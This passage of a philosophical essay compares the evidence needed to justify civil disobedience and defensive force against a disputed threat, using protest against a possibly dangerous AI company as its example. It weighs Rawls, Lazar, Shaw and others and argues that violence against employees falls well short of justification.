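# Civil disobedience and defensive force when the threat is disputed

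## The question and the terms it needs

Civil disobedience is deliberate, principled lawbreaking in protest. Defensive force is the use of harm or coercion to stop someone from wrongfully harming oneself or others. Philosophers mostly study the two separately, civil disobedience as part of the theory of democracy and defensive force as part of the ethics of killing and war. Both become relevant when people believe that someone else's lawful work will cause a disaster, because they may see themselves as protesters, defenders, or both.

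Suppose a company is developing an artificial intelligence system that some experts think could kill a very large number of people. Other, equally qualified experts find this far-fetched. A woman who sides with the worried experts could join a legal march past the company's office or go on hunger strike outside it. She could sit down in the lobby and refuse to leave, or chain the entrance shut to keep employees out. More drastically, she could sabotage the company's equipment or attack one of its employees. Which of these may she do, if informed people doubt that the danger exists?

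Most people would say that the march needs no special justification and that the attack is out of the question. It is harder to explain why, and to say at what point between the two the need for good evidence starts to increase. She holds a *threat belief*, meaning that she thinks someone's conduct will, or may well, cause grave harm to others. The belief is *contested* because informed people, including experts, disagree about it. Her *epistemic warrant* is how well her evidence and reasoning support the belief she acts on. Two people can hold the same contested belief with very different warrant if one has spent a year on the technical arguments and the other has watched a video.

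### Civil disobedience

The standard definition comes from the American philosopher John Rawls, in *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*, an extract from his book *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He defines civil disobedience as "a public, nonviolent, conscientious yet political act contrary to law", which usually aims to change a government's laws or policies. Four features matter for the question here, and Rawls gives a reason for each:

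- The act is public. The protester breaks the law openly and with fair notice, and Rawls compares what she does to public speech.
- It aims to persuade. She addresses the majority's sense of justice and asks people to reconsider.
- It is nonviolent. Rawls thinks that injuring people is incompatible with addressing them. Civil disobedience may warn and admonish, he writes, but "it is not itself a threat".
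- The protester accepts the legal consequences. This shows fidelity to law in general, and it gives other people some reason to think her sincere.

Rawls allows a protester to break a law she doesn't object to, such as a traffic or trespass law, to present her case. This matters here because no outsider can directly disobey a company's decision to build something. Rawls was writing about protest against governments in a nearly just democracy, so applying his definition to a protest at a company stretches it a little. *Civil Disobedience*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a broader account. It allows the protester to object to institutions and practices as well as laws, and requires her to be sincere but not correct, or even entirely reasonable. A sit-in can therefore be civil disobedience even if the protester's belief about the threat is false, though the false belief may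 keep it from being justified.

The six responses fit the definition to different degrees. The march is legal protest. The hunger strike may break no law either, though Gandhi thought hunger strikes coercive and violent, and distinguished them from fasts that apply moral pressure. The sit-in is the standard example of civil disobedience. The chained door is harder to classify because it compels people as well as addressing them. Some theorists hold that civil disobedience can only persuade, whereas Martin Luther King Jr. came to think that nonviolent protest needed "some form of constructive coercive power". Sabotage usually counts as *uncivil disobedience*, a term for principled lawbreaking that is covert, violent, evasive or offensive. But some scholars treat minor, symbolic damage, such as pacifists hammering on the nose cones of warheads, as nonviolent, and Kimberley Brownlee does not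 require civil disobedience to be nonviolent. An attack on a person falls well outside Rawls's definition.

Rawls also gives conditions for justified civil disobedience. The injustice should be substantial and clear. The protester should have made normal political appeals in good faith and seen them fail. Where many groups have an equally good case, they may have to limit their protests so that together they do not damage a just constitution.

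The demand for clarity is awkward for anyone whose belief about a threat is disputed. Rawls thinks people should not normally use civil disobedience against, say, a tax law, because judging economic policy takes speculative theory, a great deal of statistics and "shrewd judgment and plain hunch". On such questions it is hard to keep one's own prejudice in check and harder to convince others of one's good faith, so he leaves them to ordinary politics. A forecast of what an AI system will do in a few years looks much more like the tax case than like racial segregation, which anyone could see. So Rawls, who gave the standard definition of civil disobedience, does not obviously agree that weak evidence can justify it.

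A protester could reply that Rawls was thinking of disputes over the distribution of wealth, where he expects the parties to reach a reasonable compromise, and that no compromise is possible after a catastrophe. I think this is a somewhat plausible reading of Rawls, but the reply assumes that the catastrophe is a real possibility, which her critics deny.

### Defensive force

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (Jonathan Parry and Helen Frowe, 2021, revised September 2026) starts from a simple case. A jealous attacker is trying to kill his victim, who can survive only by killing the attacker. Almost everyone except strict pacifists thinks the victim may do so. Explaining why this is permissible, and within what limits, requires several conditions.

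**Liability.** A person is liable to defensive harm if she has lost her right against it through her own conduct. The attacker is liable, so he has no complaint and may not fight back. A *lesser-evil* justification applies when the person harmed keeps his right, as when an engineer diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one. The good must then greatly outweigh the harm. The bigger the disaster someone fears, the easier that test seems to pass, so the justification depends on whether the disaster is real and whether the harm would prevent it.

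Even when a threat is real, philosophers disagree about what makes a person liable. On the *culpability* account she must be blameworthy for the threat. On the *responsibility* account she need only be morally responsible for it, which Michael Otsuka takes to mean that she is of sound mind, in control of her actions and aware that they are dangerous. On Judith Jarvis Thomson's *causal* account it is enough that she will violate someone's right unless she is stopped. An employee might believe, on good grounds, that her company's work is safe. She is not liable on the culpability account even if she turns out to be wrong, but she may be on the other two. Philosophers also disagree about people who contribute only a little to a threat. Several writers argue that most civilians who help an unjust war effort do too little to be liable to lethal force.

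Under the **necessity** condition, force is permissible only if no less harmful act would avert the threat. In practice, this requires judging how likely each act is to succeed. Parry and Frowe imagine a victim who can either kill his attacker, with a 0.9 chance of saving himself, or break the attacker's arm, with a 0.1 chance. Killing seems necessary, but it may not be if breaking the arm has a 0.7 chance of success. On the usual reading, harm that cannot avert the threat also fails the condition, though some philosophers defend futile resistance as a way for victims to assert their dignity.

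**Proportionality** requires that the harm not be excessive in relation to the good. Someone who can avoid a slap only by killing the attacker must put up with the slap. The limit is much stricter for harm to bystanders than for harm to the attacker.

The law commonly also requires **imminence**, meaning that the attack must be about to happen. *Self-Defense Without Imminence (2019)*, a law article, sets out this rule and argues for dropping it, because if force really is the only way to stop an attack, it shouldn't matter that the attack is still some way off. This is persuasive as a point about principle, but the argument assumes that the force is necessary, and someone who fears a distant harm rarely knows that. A defender can see an attack that is under way but can only predict one that is years away, and other people have time to act before it happens. So even if imminence has no moral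 importance of its own, requiring it rules out many cases in which the defender's warrant is poor.

How probable must a threat be to justify defensive force? In *Self-Defense* (2011), Larry Alexander points out that all self-defence comes before the harm it is meant to prevent, yet he finds almost nothing in the large literature on what standard of evidence should govern it. The gap has narrowed since, and Parry and Frowe describe a growing literature on defence under uncertainty, but they acknowledge that most of the debate, including most of their own entry, is about what is permissible given the facts.

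### Facts, evidence and beliefs

That qualification, "given the facts", comes from a distinction that the philosopher Derek Parfit drew in *On What Matters*. *Not Knowing Everything That Matters*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, explains it. An act is wrong in the *fact-relative* sense if it would be wrong for someone who knew all the morally relevant facts. It is wrong in the *evidence-relative* sense if it would be wrong assuming the truth of what the available evidence gives us decisive reason to believe, and in the *belief-relative* sense if it would be wrong assuming the truth of the agent's own beliefs.

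Parry and Frowe's example of a reasonable mistake, taken from Jeff McMahan, shows how the three differ. A homeowner sees on the news that a murderer has escaped from the local prison. The murderer's identical twin, who is innocent and unaware of the escape, breaks down nearby and rings her doorbell to ask for a telephone. She takes him for the murderer and aims her shotgun. Shooting him would be wrong given the facts, but it seems permissible given her evidence and is permissible given her beliefs. If she had seen no news and simply assumed that anyone at the door after dark was a killer, shooting him would still be permissible relative to her beliefs, but her evidence would no longer support it.

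Even in the original story, the homeowner's good evidence does not take away the twin's rights, because he has done nothing to forfeit them. Defenders of the responsibility account think the homeowner is the one liable to defensive force, since she is responsible for an unjust threat to him even if she is blameless.

For contested threats, the evidence-relative sense is the useful one. Nobody can consult the facts about a disaster that has not happened, and the belief-relative sense would permit a sincere fanatic to do whatever would be right if his fantasies were true. However, *The Philosophers' Magazine* separates the evidence that is available from the evidence available to a particular person, and these may differ a good deal when a company is secretive. An employee may have seen test results that would alarm or reassure outsiders, who can only act on what has come out.

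### Four beliefs

Someone who acts against a perceived threat relies on four beliefs: that the threat is real, that this act would help, that milder means have failed, and that the right people will bear the burden. Arguments about protest against a danger tend to focus on the first.

In the case of the chained door, the woman may be right that the system is dangerous, but closing an office for a morning may not make anyone safer, since the delay is trivial and the publicity might win people over or put them off. Milder means may not have failed, either. Rawls does not ask her to exhaust every legal avenue, since one can always make another speech, but he does ask that appeals made in good faith have met with indifference. The chain also stops the cleaners and the receptionist along with the executives, and who bears a burden can matter more than how big it is. In *The Limits of Self-Defense*,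 McMahan describes a victim who can either break his attacker's arm or act in a way that inflicts a smaller harm on an innocent bystander. He thinks the victim should break the arm, because the attacker is liable to that harm and the bystander is not liable to any.

The uncertainty in these beliefs also compounds. Suppose she is 80 per cent confident that the threat is real, 80 per cent confident that her act would help if it is, and equally confident of each remaining belief given the ones before it. Her confidence that all four hold is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 per cent. The figures are invented, but confidence in all four beliefs is generally lower than confidence in any one of them, and someone who feels sure of the danger can easily miss this. Rawls notes a related temptation for a minority with a grievance to think its claims as strong as anyone else's.

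How much each belief matters depends on the act. If a march turns out to be useless, the marchers have mostly lost their own time. But if an attack on an employee turns out to be useless, or the employee turns out not to be liable, the attackers have gravely wronged that person, even if the threat was real.

### The thesis and its rival

This report tests the thesis that civil disobedience needs less warrant than defensive force because of four features. It is nonviolent, so a mistake does less harm. It is public and aims to persuade, so other people can examine the protester's reasons and refuse what she asks. She also accepts punishment, so she bears some of the harm of her own error and has a motive to think before she acts.

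In discussing war between states, Rawls says that when a country's right to fight is "questionable and uncertain", the limits on the means it may use become all the more severe. Applied to protest, this suggests that doubt about the cause should push people towards gentler methods but need not forbid them to act.

The rival view comes in two versions. The first holds that the protester owes the same care as the defender, including a duty to check her beliefs before acting, because she breaks the law on her own judgement, burdens people who never agreed to it, and asks the public to trust her about a danger. The second holds that the standard of evidence depends on how much harm an act would do if the beliefs behind it were false, not on the four features themselves. A covert act that hurts nobody could therefore need less evidence than an open blockade of a hospital road. Ronald Dworkin's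 distinction between disobedience that tries to change minds and disobedience that tries to make a policy harder to pursue also challenges the thesis, since a single blockade can do both.

The evidence for choosing between these views begins with philosophical arguments about error and its consequences, persuasion, punishment, and the duty to check one's beliefs. Courts have faced a version of the question when protesters, in San Francisco and elsewhere, claimed that they were preventing a greater harm. Studies of protest bear on whether disruption helps, and expert surveys and company disclosures bear on whether the danger from AI is real. The record of protests at AI companies shows which of the six responses people have chosen.

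## Nonviolence and the cost of being wrong

Of the four features, nonviolence is the most direct reason to think that civil disobedience needs less evidence than defensive force, because a mistaken sit-in does far less damage than a mistaken attack. Someone who thinks the milk may be off pours it away, because at worst she wastes a pint, but she wouldn't agree to an operation on equally thin evidence. Similarly, an English court decides civil cases on the balance of probabilities but convicts only on proof beyond reasonable doubt. Elizabeth Shaw (2024), in *Expanding The Scope of The Epistemic Argument to Cover Nonpunitive Incapacitation*, a paper on criminal justice, thinks the best moral rationale for this difference lies largely in how severe and stigmatic criminal punishment is. She does not think that criminal charges are any more doubtful than civil claims.

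It also matters whether anyone can undo the mistake. Office staff who lose a morning to a sit-in can catch up, and a company can recover some of its losses in court, but nobody can compensate a dead person. A protester who has only broken a lock can also stop, apologise and pay for the lock if new test results reassure her a month later.

### The break-even probability

Let *p* be the probability that the threat is real, given the evidence available to the woman deciding whether to act against the AI company.

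- If the threat is real, her act averts it. Call the harm averted *B*, after subtracting any harm the act does to people who are liable to it.
- If the threat is not real, her act averts nothing and harms someone who was never liable. Call that harm *C*. Most people think it worse to inflict a harm on someone who has a right against it than to fail to prevent an equal harm, so *C* gets an extra weight, *w*.

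The expected benefit of acting is *pB* and the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*wC*. Setting the two equal and solving for *p* gives the break-even probability:

*p** = *wC* / (*wC* + *B*)

Below *p**, acting does more harm than good in expectation.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a death counts as 1,000 units of harm and that blockading an office for a morning does 10 units, spread over everyone it delays. Let *w* be 10 and *B* be 1,000, so that one life is at stake. The blockade breaks even at a probability of 100/1,100, or about 9 per cent, and a killing at 10,000/11,000, or about 91 per cent. The killing has the higher threshold on any numbers that make it the more harmful act. So the woman could blockade the company over a danger that she thinks probably isn't real, but she would have to be nearly sure before using lethal force. This follows from the thesis, and it seems about right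 at these stakes.

In *Risky Killing*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2017) does a similar calculation in reverse, to infer a person's values from her choice. Allie, a demolition worker, blows up a building to clear a site for development and kills Bruce, who was trapped inside. In one version the building has been silent, and she puts the chance that someone is in it at 1 per cent. In another she hears a voice that could be a television, and puts the chance at 80 per cent. By going ahead at 80 per cent, she treats an innocent life as worth at most 1.25 times the profits from the site (1 ÷ 0.8). At 1 per cent, she may value it at up to 100 times the profits. Lazar concludes that she wrongs Bruce more gravely in the second version, although he dies in both.

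### When the stakes are very large

Suppose instead that the woman fears a disaster that would kill 10,000 people, so that *B* is 10 million.

| Act | Harm if the belief is false (*C*) | Break-even probability, *B* = 1,000 | Break-even probability, *B* = 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blockade | 10 | about 9% | about 0.001% |
| Killing | 1,000 | about 91% | about 0.1% |

Killing still needs better evidence than a blockade does. The break-even odds are *wC*/*B*, so they are 100 times higher for the killing, whatever the stakes. But anyone who takes the threat at all seriously will think its odds exceed a threshold of one in a thousand. If she fears the death of all eight billion people alive, *B* is 8 trillion and the threshold for killing falls to about one in 800 million, so with catastrophic stakes the formula would justify almost anything.

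This is a reason to distrust the formula rather than accept the violence. If a thousand people each killed someone on evidence that barely met a one-in-a-thousand threshold, about 999 of the killings would have prevented nothing. The formula would also permit violence by anyone who feared a large enough harm. Someone convinced that delaying AI will kill millions of people by holding back new medicines could use the same arithmetic to justify attacking the protesters. Decision theorists call a closely related problem Pascal's mugging. An unarmed stranger asks a man for his wallet and promises a reward so large that it makes up for the tiny chance of receiving it.

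### Rights that resist large stakes

One response is that *w* is too small. Lazar also gives a reason to think it isn't constant. In another pair of cases, Allie suspects that a man on a building is a sniper firing into a crowd. In the first, she has a radio report and a telescope, and puts the chance that he is innocent at 1 per cent. In the second, she has neither, can only dimly make him out, and puts the chance at 80 per cent. In both cases she blows up the building and kills the man, Bruce, who was holding a camera with a long lens. Lazar thinks the second killing is worse, because it shows less respect for Bruce and leaves his safety more to luck. He also thinks the wrong grows at an increasing rate as the victim's innocence becomes more likely.

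On this view *w* should be very large when the evidence is weak. If it rises from 10 to 1,000, killing to avert the 10,000-death disaster requires a probability of about 9 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent. But for a disaster a thousand times larger, the threshold falls to about 0.01 per cent, even with the higher weight. No finite weight solves the problem, because people can always fear a larger disaster.

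Lazar's argument also depends on what Allie believes. He imagines that she hears a human cry from a building in central London and sincerely takes it for the call of a bushbaby. He calls this a very stupid mistake, but he doesn't think it shows the disrespect she would show by ignoring a cry she knew to be human. Warrant, by contrast, depends on evidence, so *p* in the formula must be the probability the evidence supports, however sure the person feels.

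Another response is that large stakes never override the right not to be killed. If an employee is not liable, the woman may not kill him, whatever she thinks will happen otherwise. But this also means that nobody may kill one innocent person to save everyone else, which is hard to accept. The view also needs a rule for cases in which nobody is sure who is liable, because a ban on every risk of killing an innocent person would forbid nearly all lethal self-defence.

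A fixed threshold, such as 95 per cent, has a different problem, which Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised in 2006. Suppose a defender is 96 per cent sure that each of two attackers is liable, and the two cases are independent. Under the threshold she may kill either one but not both, because the chance that both are liable is only about 92 per cent. In *In dubious battle* (2018), Lazar argues that a threshold equivalent to proof beyond reasonable doubt faces insurmountable obstacles, and that people who believe in rights should fit them into decision theory instead. In *Duty and Doubt*, he defends simple decision theory against their suspicions.

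The lesser-evil justification, on which rights give way only when the stakes are high enough, lies between the two. But a right could give way to a well-established disaster and not to a tiny chance of a bigger one, so anyone who accepts this justification needs to say how well established the case for harming someone has to be.

### A credible justification for serious harm

Shaw discusses the principle that intentionally inflicting serious harm is wrong unless the moral argument for it meets a high standard of credibility. Critics of retributive punishment use this principle to argue that the state should not make people suffer based on a disputed theory of free will. Shaw extends it to the philosopher Gregg Caruso's proposal to detain dangerous offenders without punishing them, much as a state might quarantine people with an infectious disease. Caruso thinks the detention is exempt from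 the high standard because its purpose is humane. Shaw disagrees, because the detention could last for decades. She thinks the severity of the harm largely determines how high the standard is, and doubts about the argument affect only whether it meets that standard.

If the principle applies to individuals as well as states, it restores much of the difference between the two acts. Making people lose a morning's work is not a severe harm, so the argument for a blockade can be weaker. Injuring or killing someone is a severe harm, and the size of the feared disaster does not lower the standard for justifying it.

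However, Shaw applies the standard to the moral argument as a whole, not to the probability of the disaster. If pressing a button carried a 10 per cent risk of destroying the world, she thinks that using coercion to stop someone from pressing it would be justified beyond reasonable doubt. This seems correct, so an opponent of violence cannot simply point out that the danger from AI is uncertain.

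The AI company differs from Shaw's button case in three ways, though. Shaw stipulates the 10 per cent, whereas informed people disagree about how likely an AI disaster is. Restraining the person at the button prevents the disaster, but the company can carry on without any particular employee. It is also clear whom to restrain in Shaw's case, while philosophers disagree about what would make an employee liable. An argument for attacking an employee depends on all of these doubtful steps, so it falls well short of a high standard of credibility even if the worried experts are right about the danger.

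Shaw also uses a distinction from Victor Tadros, a philosopher of criminal law. *Eliminative* harm stops a threat the victim himself poses, as when a defender shoots a man who is about to detonate a bomb. *Manipulative* harm, such as punishing an innocent person to prevent a riot, uses the victim for some further purpose and is much harder to justify. An attack on one researcher at a large company would hardly slow the work, so it could succeed only by frightening his colleagues or attracting attention. This makes it mostly manipulative, even if the danger is real.

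### Whether violence would avert the danger

The formula assumes that if the threat is real, the act averts it. This is very generous to the attacker. Let *q* be the chance that the act prevents the disaster, and *r* the chance that it backfires and brings about a disaster that would otherwise not have happened. The benefit is then (*q* − *r*)*B*, and the break-even probability becomes:

*p** = *wC* / (*wC* + (*q* − *r*)*B*)

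If an attack is a tenth of a percentage point more likely to prevent the 10,000-death disaster than to cause it, the threshold for killing rises from 0.1 per cent to 50 per cent. The same advantage raises the threshold for a blockade from 0.001 per cent to about 1 per cent, so a blockade still needs little evidence. If *r* is at least *q*, no probability is high enough to justify either act. Larger stakes don't change this, because they multiply the damage from backfiring as much as the gain from success.

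Violence against a company could easily backfire. The company can replace its staff and tighten its security, and a government can use an attack as grounds to treat peaceful critics as suspects. After the defeat of Hong Kong's democracy movement of 2019 and 2020, authorities used the violence of some protesters to justify mass arrests and harsher laws. An attack on an AI company might also silence worried researchers inside it, who are among those best placed to make its work safer.

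Ten-Herng Lai (2019), in *Justifying Uncivil Disobedience*, is more optimistic about what violence can achieve. He appeals to the *positive radical flank effect*, in which a violent group strengthens the bargaining position of a peaceful one. Officials negotiate with the moderates because they worry about who will replace those moderates. Lai's example is the civil rights movement. Malcolm X told Coretta Scott King that white people might be more willing to listen to her husband if they understood the alternative.

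This effect is possible, and historical data on violent and nonviolent campaigns are relevant to how common it is. But an attacker needs good evidence that *q* is greater than *r* in her own case, and she is unlikely to have it when the threat has no precedent and people dispute what would reduce it.

If the protester is wrong about the threat, an act that stopped the company would also stop a system that might have been useful. *C* should include this loss, which may grow with the effectiveness of the sabotage and could be much larger than the damage to the equipment.

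Even a useful attack would have to meet the necessity condition. Avia Pasternak, a political philosopher, argues that some violent protests meet it because the protesters are marginalised citizens with little access to institutions or peaceful protest. Her argument does not extend easily to people who fear AI, many of whom can publish, lobby, sue and speak to journalists.

### The blockade as mild defence

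A blockade that keeps people from working on a dangerous system could itself be a very gentle form of defence, though the comparison so far has treated it as protest and only the killing as defence. If so, both acts must meet the same conditions, and calling the blockade "civil disobedience" does not change the evidence needed to justify it.

The political philosopher Jason Brennan offers one argument for this conclusion in *When All Else Fails* (2019). He defends the *moral parity thesis*, which says that government agents have no special immunity from defensive action. If a person may deceive, obstruct or use force against a private wrongdoer to protect herself or others, she may do the same to an official who is committing the same wrong. Brennan distinguishes this from civil disobedience because a defender is trying to stop an injustice rather than change the law, so she has no general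 duty to act in public or accept punishment.

Brennan writes about injustice by the state, but his reasoning seems to extend to companies. If legal authority gives an official no immunity from defensive action, legal permission to build something hardly gives a company any. This removes only one objection to defensive action, that the conduct is lawful, and the ordinary conditions of defence still apply. The woman at the company's door needs good reasons for believing that it poses a threat, much as someone who restrains a stranger in the street needs good reasons for thinking he is planning a massacre.

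According to a review on the academic blog Crooked Timber, Candice Delmas argues in *A Duty to Resist* (2018) that in unjust societies, the main reasons philosophers give for obeying the law become reasons to resist. One is a Samaritan duty to rescue people from grave danger. A person who believes that a company is endangering millions could easily think she has this duty, but whether she does depends on whether the danger exists.

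Delmas accepts covert and sometimes forceful resistance, but not force against everyone with dangerous views. The reviewer reports that she thinks violence is justified in self-defence and in defence of others in grave danger. Punching a Nazi who is only talking to a camera would normally go too far, though the reviewer adds that throwing flour and eggs at him would probably have been acceptable.

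Lai makes the most direct case against giving civil disobedience a special status. Its defenders often say that breaking the law is permissible when it serves the values behind the duty to obey, such as justice or rescue, better than obedience would. He replies that covert or destructive acts will sometimes serve those values better than civil disobedience does. Violence usually does more harm, which makes it harder to justify, but he thinks legitimate self-defence shows that it is not wrong in itself. Some uncivil acts also do less harm than civil ones. A leak may only embarrass a government, while a peaceful occupation of an airport runway can disrupt flights around the world.

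Comparing the leak with the runway protest gives a good argument for the second version of the rival view, that the standard of evidence depends on how much harm a mistaken act would do. If the runway protest needs more warrant than the leak, nonviolence cannot set the standard. The formula gives the same result, since violence affects it only through the size of the harm.

Nonviolence can still matter as a rule. A person who calculates whether her act is proportionate has to supply *p*, *B* and *q* herself. If she overestimates the danger, she may well overestimate the need for her act and its chance of success too. A firm rule against injuring people limits the damage even when she gets everything else wrong. It works somewhat like a speed limit, which a few skilled drivers could break safely but which protects everyone from drivers who wrongly think they are skilled. The rule will occasionally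 forbid something that would have been right, but this seems worth accepting when the threat is contested, because the people most tempted to make an exception are the surest of themselves, and they can't use the formula to find out that they are wrong.

Lai's defence of sabotage has a similar limitation. He thinks sabotage against an environmental hazard is the most appropriate response if it "will genuinely save people's lives", but when the threat is disputed, people disagree about whether it will.

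### Who pays for a blockade

Lai also objects that civil disobedience can burden the wrong people. He relies on the stricter limit on harm to people who are not liable to it. McMahan calls this limit *wide proportionality*, and the limit for people who are potentially liable *narrow proportionality*. Lai therefore suspects that an uncivil act aimed at culpable people may be much preferable to a civil one that burdens everybody. A blockade of an AI company's office would burden several groups.

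If the danger is real, the executives are the most likely to be liable, because they choose what the company builds and profit from it. Lai describes the culpable as people who "freely and knowingly" do wrong. An executive who sincerely thinks the system is safe does not fit this description, though she may still be responsible for the threat. Helen Frowe argues in *Defensive Killing* (2014), roughly, that someone is responsible for an unjust threat if she had a reasonable opportunity to avoid posing it and intentionally failed to take it. An executive who has read the warnings and could have slowed down arguably had such an opportunity. But a blockade will barely affect her, since she can work from home.

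Among ordinary staff, an engineer contributes directly to the system, while a cleaner contributes almost nothing. A small share of responsibility may make someone liable to a small harm, so even if it would be wrong to injure the engineer, he might have no complaint about losing a morning's work. The cleaner has a much stronger complaint. She may also lose more, because an agency that employs her by the hour may not pay for a missed shift, whereas the engineer keeps his salary.

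The building's other tenants, their visitors, and drivers stuck behind a blocked road have contributed nothing to the threat. Their delays are usually short, but a blocked road can hold up an ambulance and a chained door can trap people in a fire. The example's figure of 10 units of harm applies only if nothing like this happens.

The formula can include these people. Let *C* now be the harm to those who are liable if the threat is real, and let *S* be the harm to those who are not liable either way. The break-even probability is then:

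*p** = *w*(*C* + *S*) / (*wC* + *B*)

Suppose the blockade does 10 units of harm in total and *w* is 10 as before, but its expected benefit if the threat is real is only 100, because it is unlikely to achieve much. If all the harm falls on people who would be liable, the woman needs a 50 per cent probability that the threat is real. If they bear 4 units and bystanders bear 6, she needs about 71 per cent. If bystanders bear it all, she needs to be certain. With an expected benefit of 1,000, she needs between 9 and 10 per cent in all three cases. Who bears the harm therefore matters most when a protest has little chance of success, as is usual for a single blockade.

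It is better, then, to put the burdens on the people who run the company, but this is an advantage only if the threat is real. If it isn't, nobody is liable, and the executive has as much right to get to work as the dentist does. Lai's allowance for harming the culpable does not apply exactly when the protester is mistaken. This is why the killing in the first example needed a probability of 91 per cent, even though its victim would have been fully liable if the threat had been real.

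Who has a complaint against a blockade also depends on how it is meant to work. A blockade that keeps engineers from their desks delays them because of the work they are doing. One meant to annoy or alarm commuters until politicians respond uses the commuters' lost time as a means, which is a very mild case of what Shaw calls manipulative harm. Most people tolerate small impositions from marches and strikes, and it would be unreasonable to demand near certainty about the threat from someone who closes a street for ten minutes. But anyone who loses time or pay because of a protester's forecast can fairly ask how carefully the protester made it.

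## Publicity and persuasion

A protester who acts openly gives other people a chance to notice if she is wrong. Suppose the woman who fears the AI company sits down in its lobby, hands out a leaflet explaining her reasons and waits for the police. She gets what she wants only if other people come to agree with her. The company's engineers can answer the leaflet, journalists can ask experts who doubt it, and legislators can investigate and decide not to act. If she secretly disables the company's computers instead, she stops the work on her own judgment, before anyone else has checked her reasoning.

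If a protester is wrong about the danger, the public can ignore her sit-in, but sabotage takes effect without the public's agreement. This is the main reason for thinking that persuasion needs less justification than force.

Rawls calls the electorate the final court of appeal, above judges and governments, and treats civil disobedience as a special way of appealing to it. Critics worry that everyone will then decide for himself when to break the law. Rawls replies that everyone must decide for himself, but not just as he pleases. He compares citizens to scientists. Science still works without an authority to settle which theories are true, because scientists judge the evidence by shared standards. A protester who weighs her case by shared standards too has acted responsibly, even if she is mistaken.

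The comparison holds only if other people can examine her reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes visibility, which includes acting openly and warning the authorities, from an appeal to principles that the public shares. For catching mistakes, the explanation matters more than the visibility. A crowd that blocks an office under a banner reading "Stop" is visible but gives the public no argument to consider. A warning may only help the police prevent the protest, and the public can still judge a sit-in that begins without notice. The public can even judge an act that was carried out covertly. Edward Snowden secretly copied and leaked documents about mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency, then took responsibility and defended his actions. He gave the public evidence to assess, which few sit-ins do.

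### A smaller claim to defend

Because other people make the decision, a protester sitting in the lobby can act on the belief that the danger is serious and the people in charge are neglecting it. This is a more modest belief than the saboteur's, which is something like "this system will kill us unless I stop it".

The claim that the system will kill everyone needs different evidence from the claim that the risk deserves more attention than it gets. A protester who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 5 per cent should reject the first claim but can be confident of the second. She can point to qualified experts who are worried without having to show that they are right. To see whether the risk is neglected, she can check whether any regulator has tested the system, whether legislators have held hearings, and whether the company has answered its critics.

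The modest belief can still be false. Some expert will endorse almost any fear, so a few worried experts do not show that a danger is serious. People who have lost an argument also tend to think that nobody listened. If a legislature takes evidence for a year and then declines to act, it may have made a terrible decision, but it hasn't neglected the question.

How much persuasion lowers the standard also depends on the public's judgement. Let *p* again be the probability that the danger is real. Let *B* be the harm averted by stopping a dangerous system, and *L* the loss from stopping a harmless one. Someone who can stop the company single-handedly breaks even when *pB* = (1 − *p*)*L*, so the odds that the danger is real must be at least *L*/*B*. A protester has to convince others. Let *a* be the chance that she convinces them if the danger is real, and *b* the chance that she convinces them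 if it isn't. Leaving aside the harm done by the protest itself, her break-even odds are:

*p*/(1 − *p*) = (*b*/*a*) × (*L*/*B*)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *B* is ten times *L*. Someone acting alone needs a probability of about 9 per cent.

| How the public responds | Probability the protester needs |
|---|---|
| Five times as likely to heed a true warning as a false one | about 2% |
| Equally likely to heed either | about 9% |
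| Five times as likely to heed a false warning as a true one | about 33% |

When *B* is very large, all these thresholds are tiny, as they were for violence, so how they compare matters more than the percentages. The comparison shows that leaving the decision to others is a safeguard only if they are reasonably good at telling true warnings from false ones. They could be worse at this than the protester, since false warnings can be more dramatic, and so more convincing, than true ones.

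Independent scientists, a free press and published test results all help the public judge a disputed danger. If a company keeps its results secret, even a careful public has little evidence, so a protester has good reason to demand their publication before she demands a shutdown. She could be right that people should see the results even if she is very unsure about the danger.

### Asking the majority to look again

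In Rawls's account, civil disobedience reminds the majority of principles it already accepts. Such a reminder is of little use in the dispute over AI. Hardly anyone thinks a company may risk millions of lives for profit, so the protesters and their critics already share the relevant principle. The two sides disagree about whether the company is taking such a risk, and appealing to a sense of justice cannot settle that.

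The view of civil disobedience as a plea for reconsideration suits this dispute better. The philosopher Peter Singer describes disobedience this way in *Democracy and Disobedience* (1973), a chapter of which is reprinted in *Civil Disobedience in Focus* (Bedau, 1991). A majority may act, or fail to act, without realising how much is at stake. Ordinary voting also gives mild and desperate preferences the same weight, so an indifferent majority can outvote a minority for whom the issue is vital. By breaking the law and accepting punishment, the minority shows how much it cares.

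Singer allows protesters to cause some inconvenience to test how much the majority cares about its decision. If a little disruption is enough to change the decision, the majority cannot have cared much about it, but if the majority puts up with the disruption, protesters must assume that it does care. Once it is clear that the majority won't reconsider, he says, they must abandon this kind of disobedience. He suggests a referendum as one way to find out.

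Singer also rejects Rawls's limits on what protesters may appeal to. He asks why disobedience, if it is an appeal, can't invite the majority to change its principles. Rawls thinks that cruelty to animals is wrong but that people do not owe animals justice, so on his theory no amount of officially approved cruelty to animals could justify civil disobedience. Singer finds this implausible. He adds that even violations of basic liberties are harder to spot than Rawls suggests. Timothy Leary's League for Spiritual Discovery claimed to be a religion that used LSD, so people could disagree about whether banning the drug denied its members freedom of worship.

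Singer's argument about intensity does not fit a contested threat very well. He is thinking of a minority that suffers from a decision the majority barely notices, but if an AI system killed everyone, the majority would die too. Most people care a great deal about staying alive, so if they ignore the warning, they probably haven't heard it or don't believe it. Disobedience may help with the first problem, because a commuter who sees a retired teacher being arrested may wonder what has alarmed her. It does much less about disbelief, because the strength of her feelings is poor evidence that she is right, since people who think vaccines are a plot also feel strongly.

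It is also hard to say when the majority has finished reconsidering. A legislature that dismissed warnings about one AI system has not necessarily considered a much more capable successor. A protester could use this to justify resuming civil disobedience after every release. A fair rule would reopen the question when there is new evidence, but not merely because protesters feel renewed conviction.

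### Repairing a democratic failure

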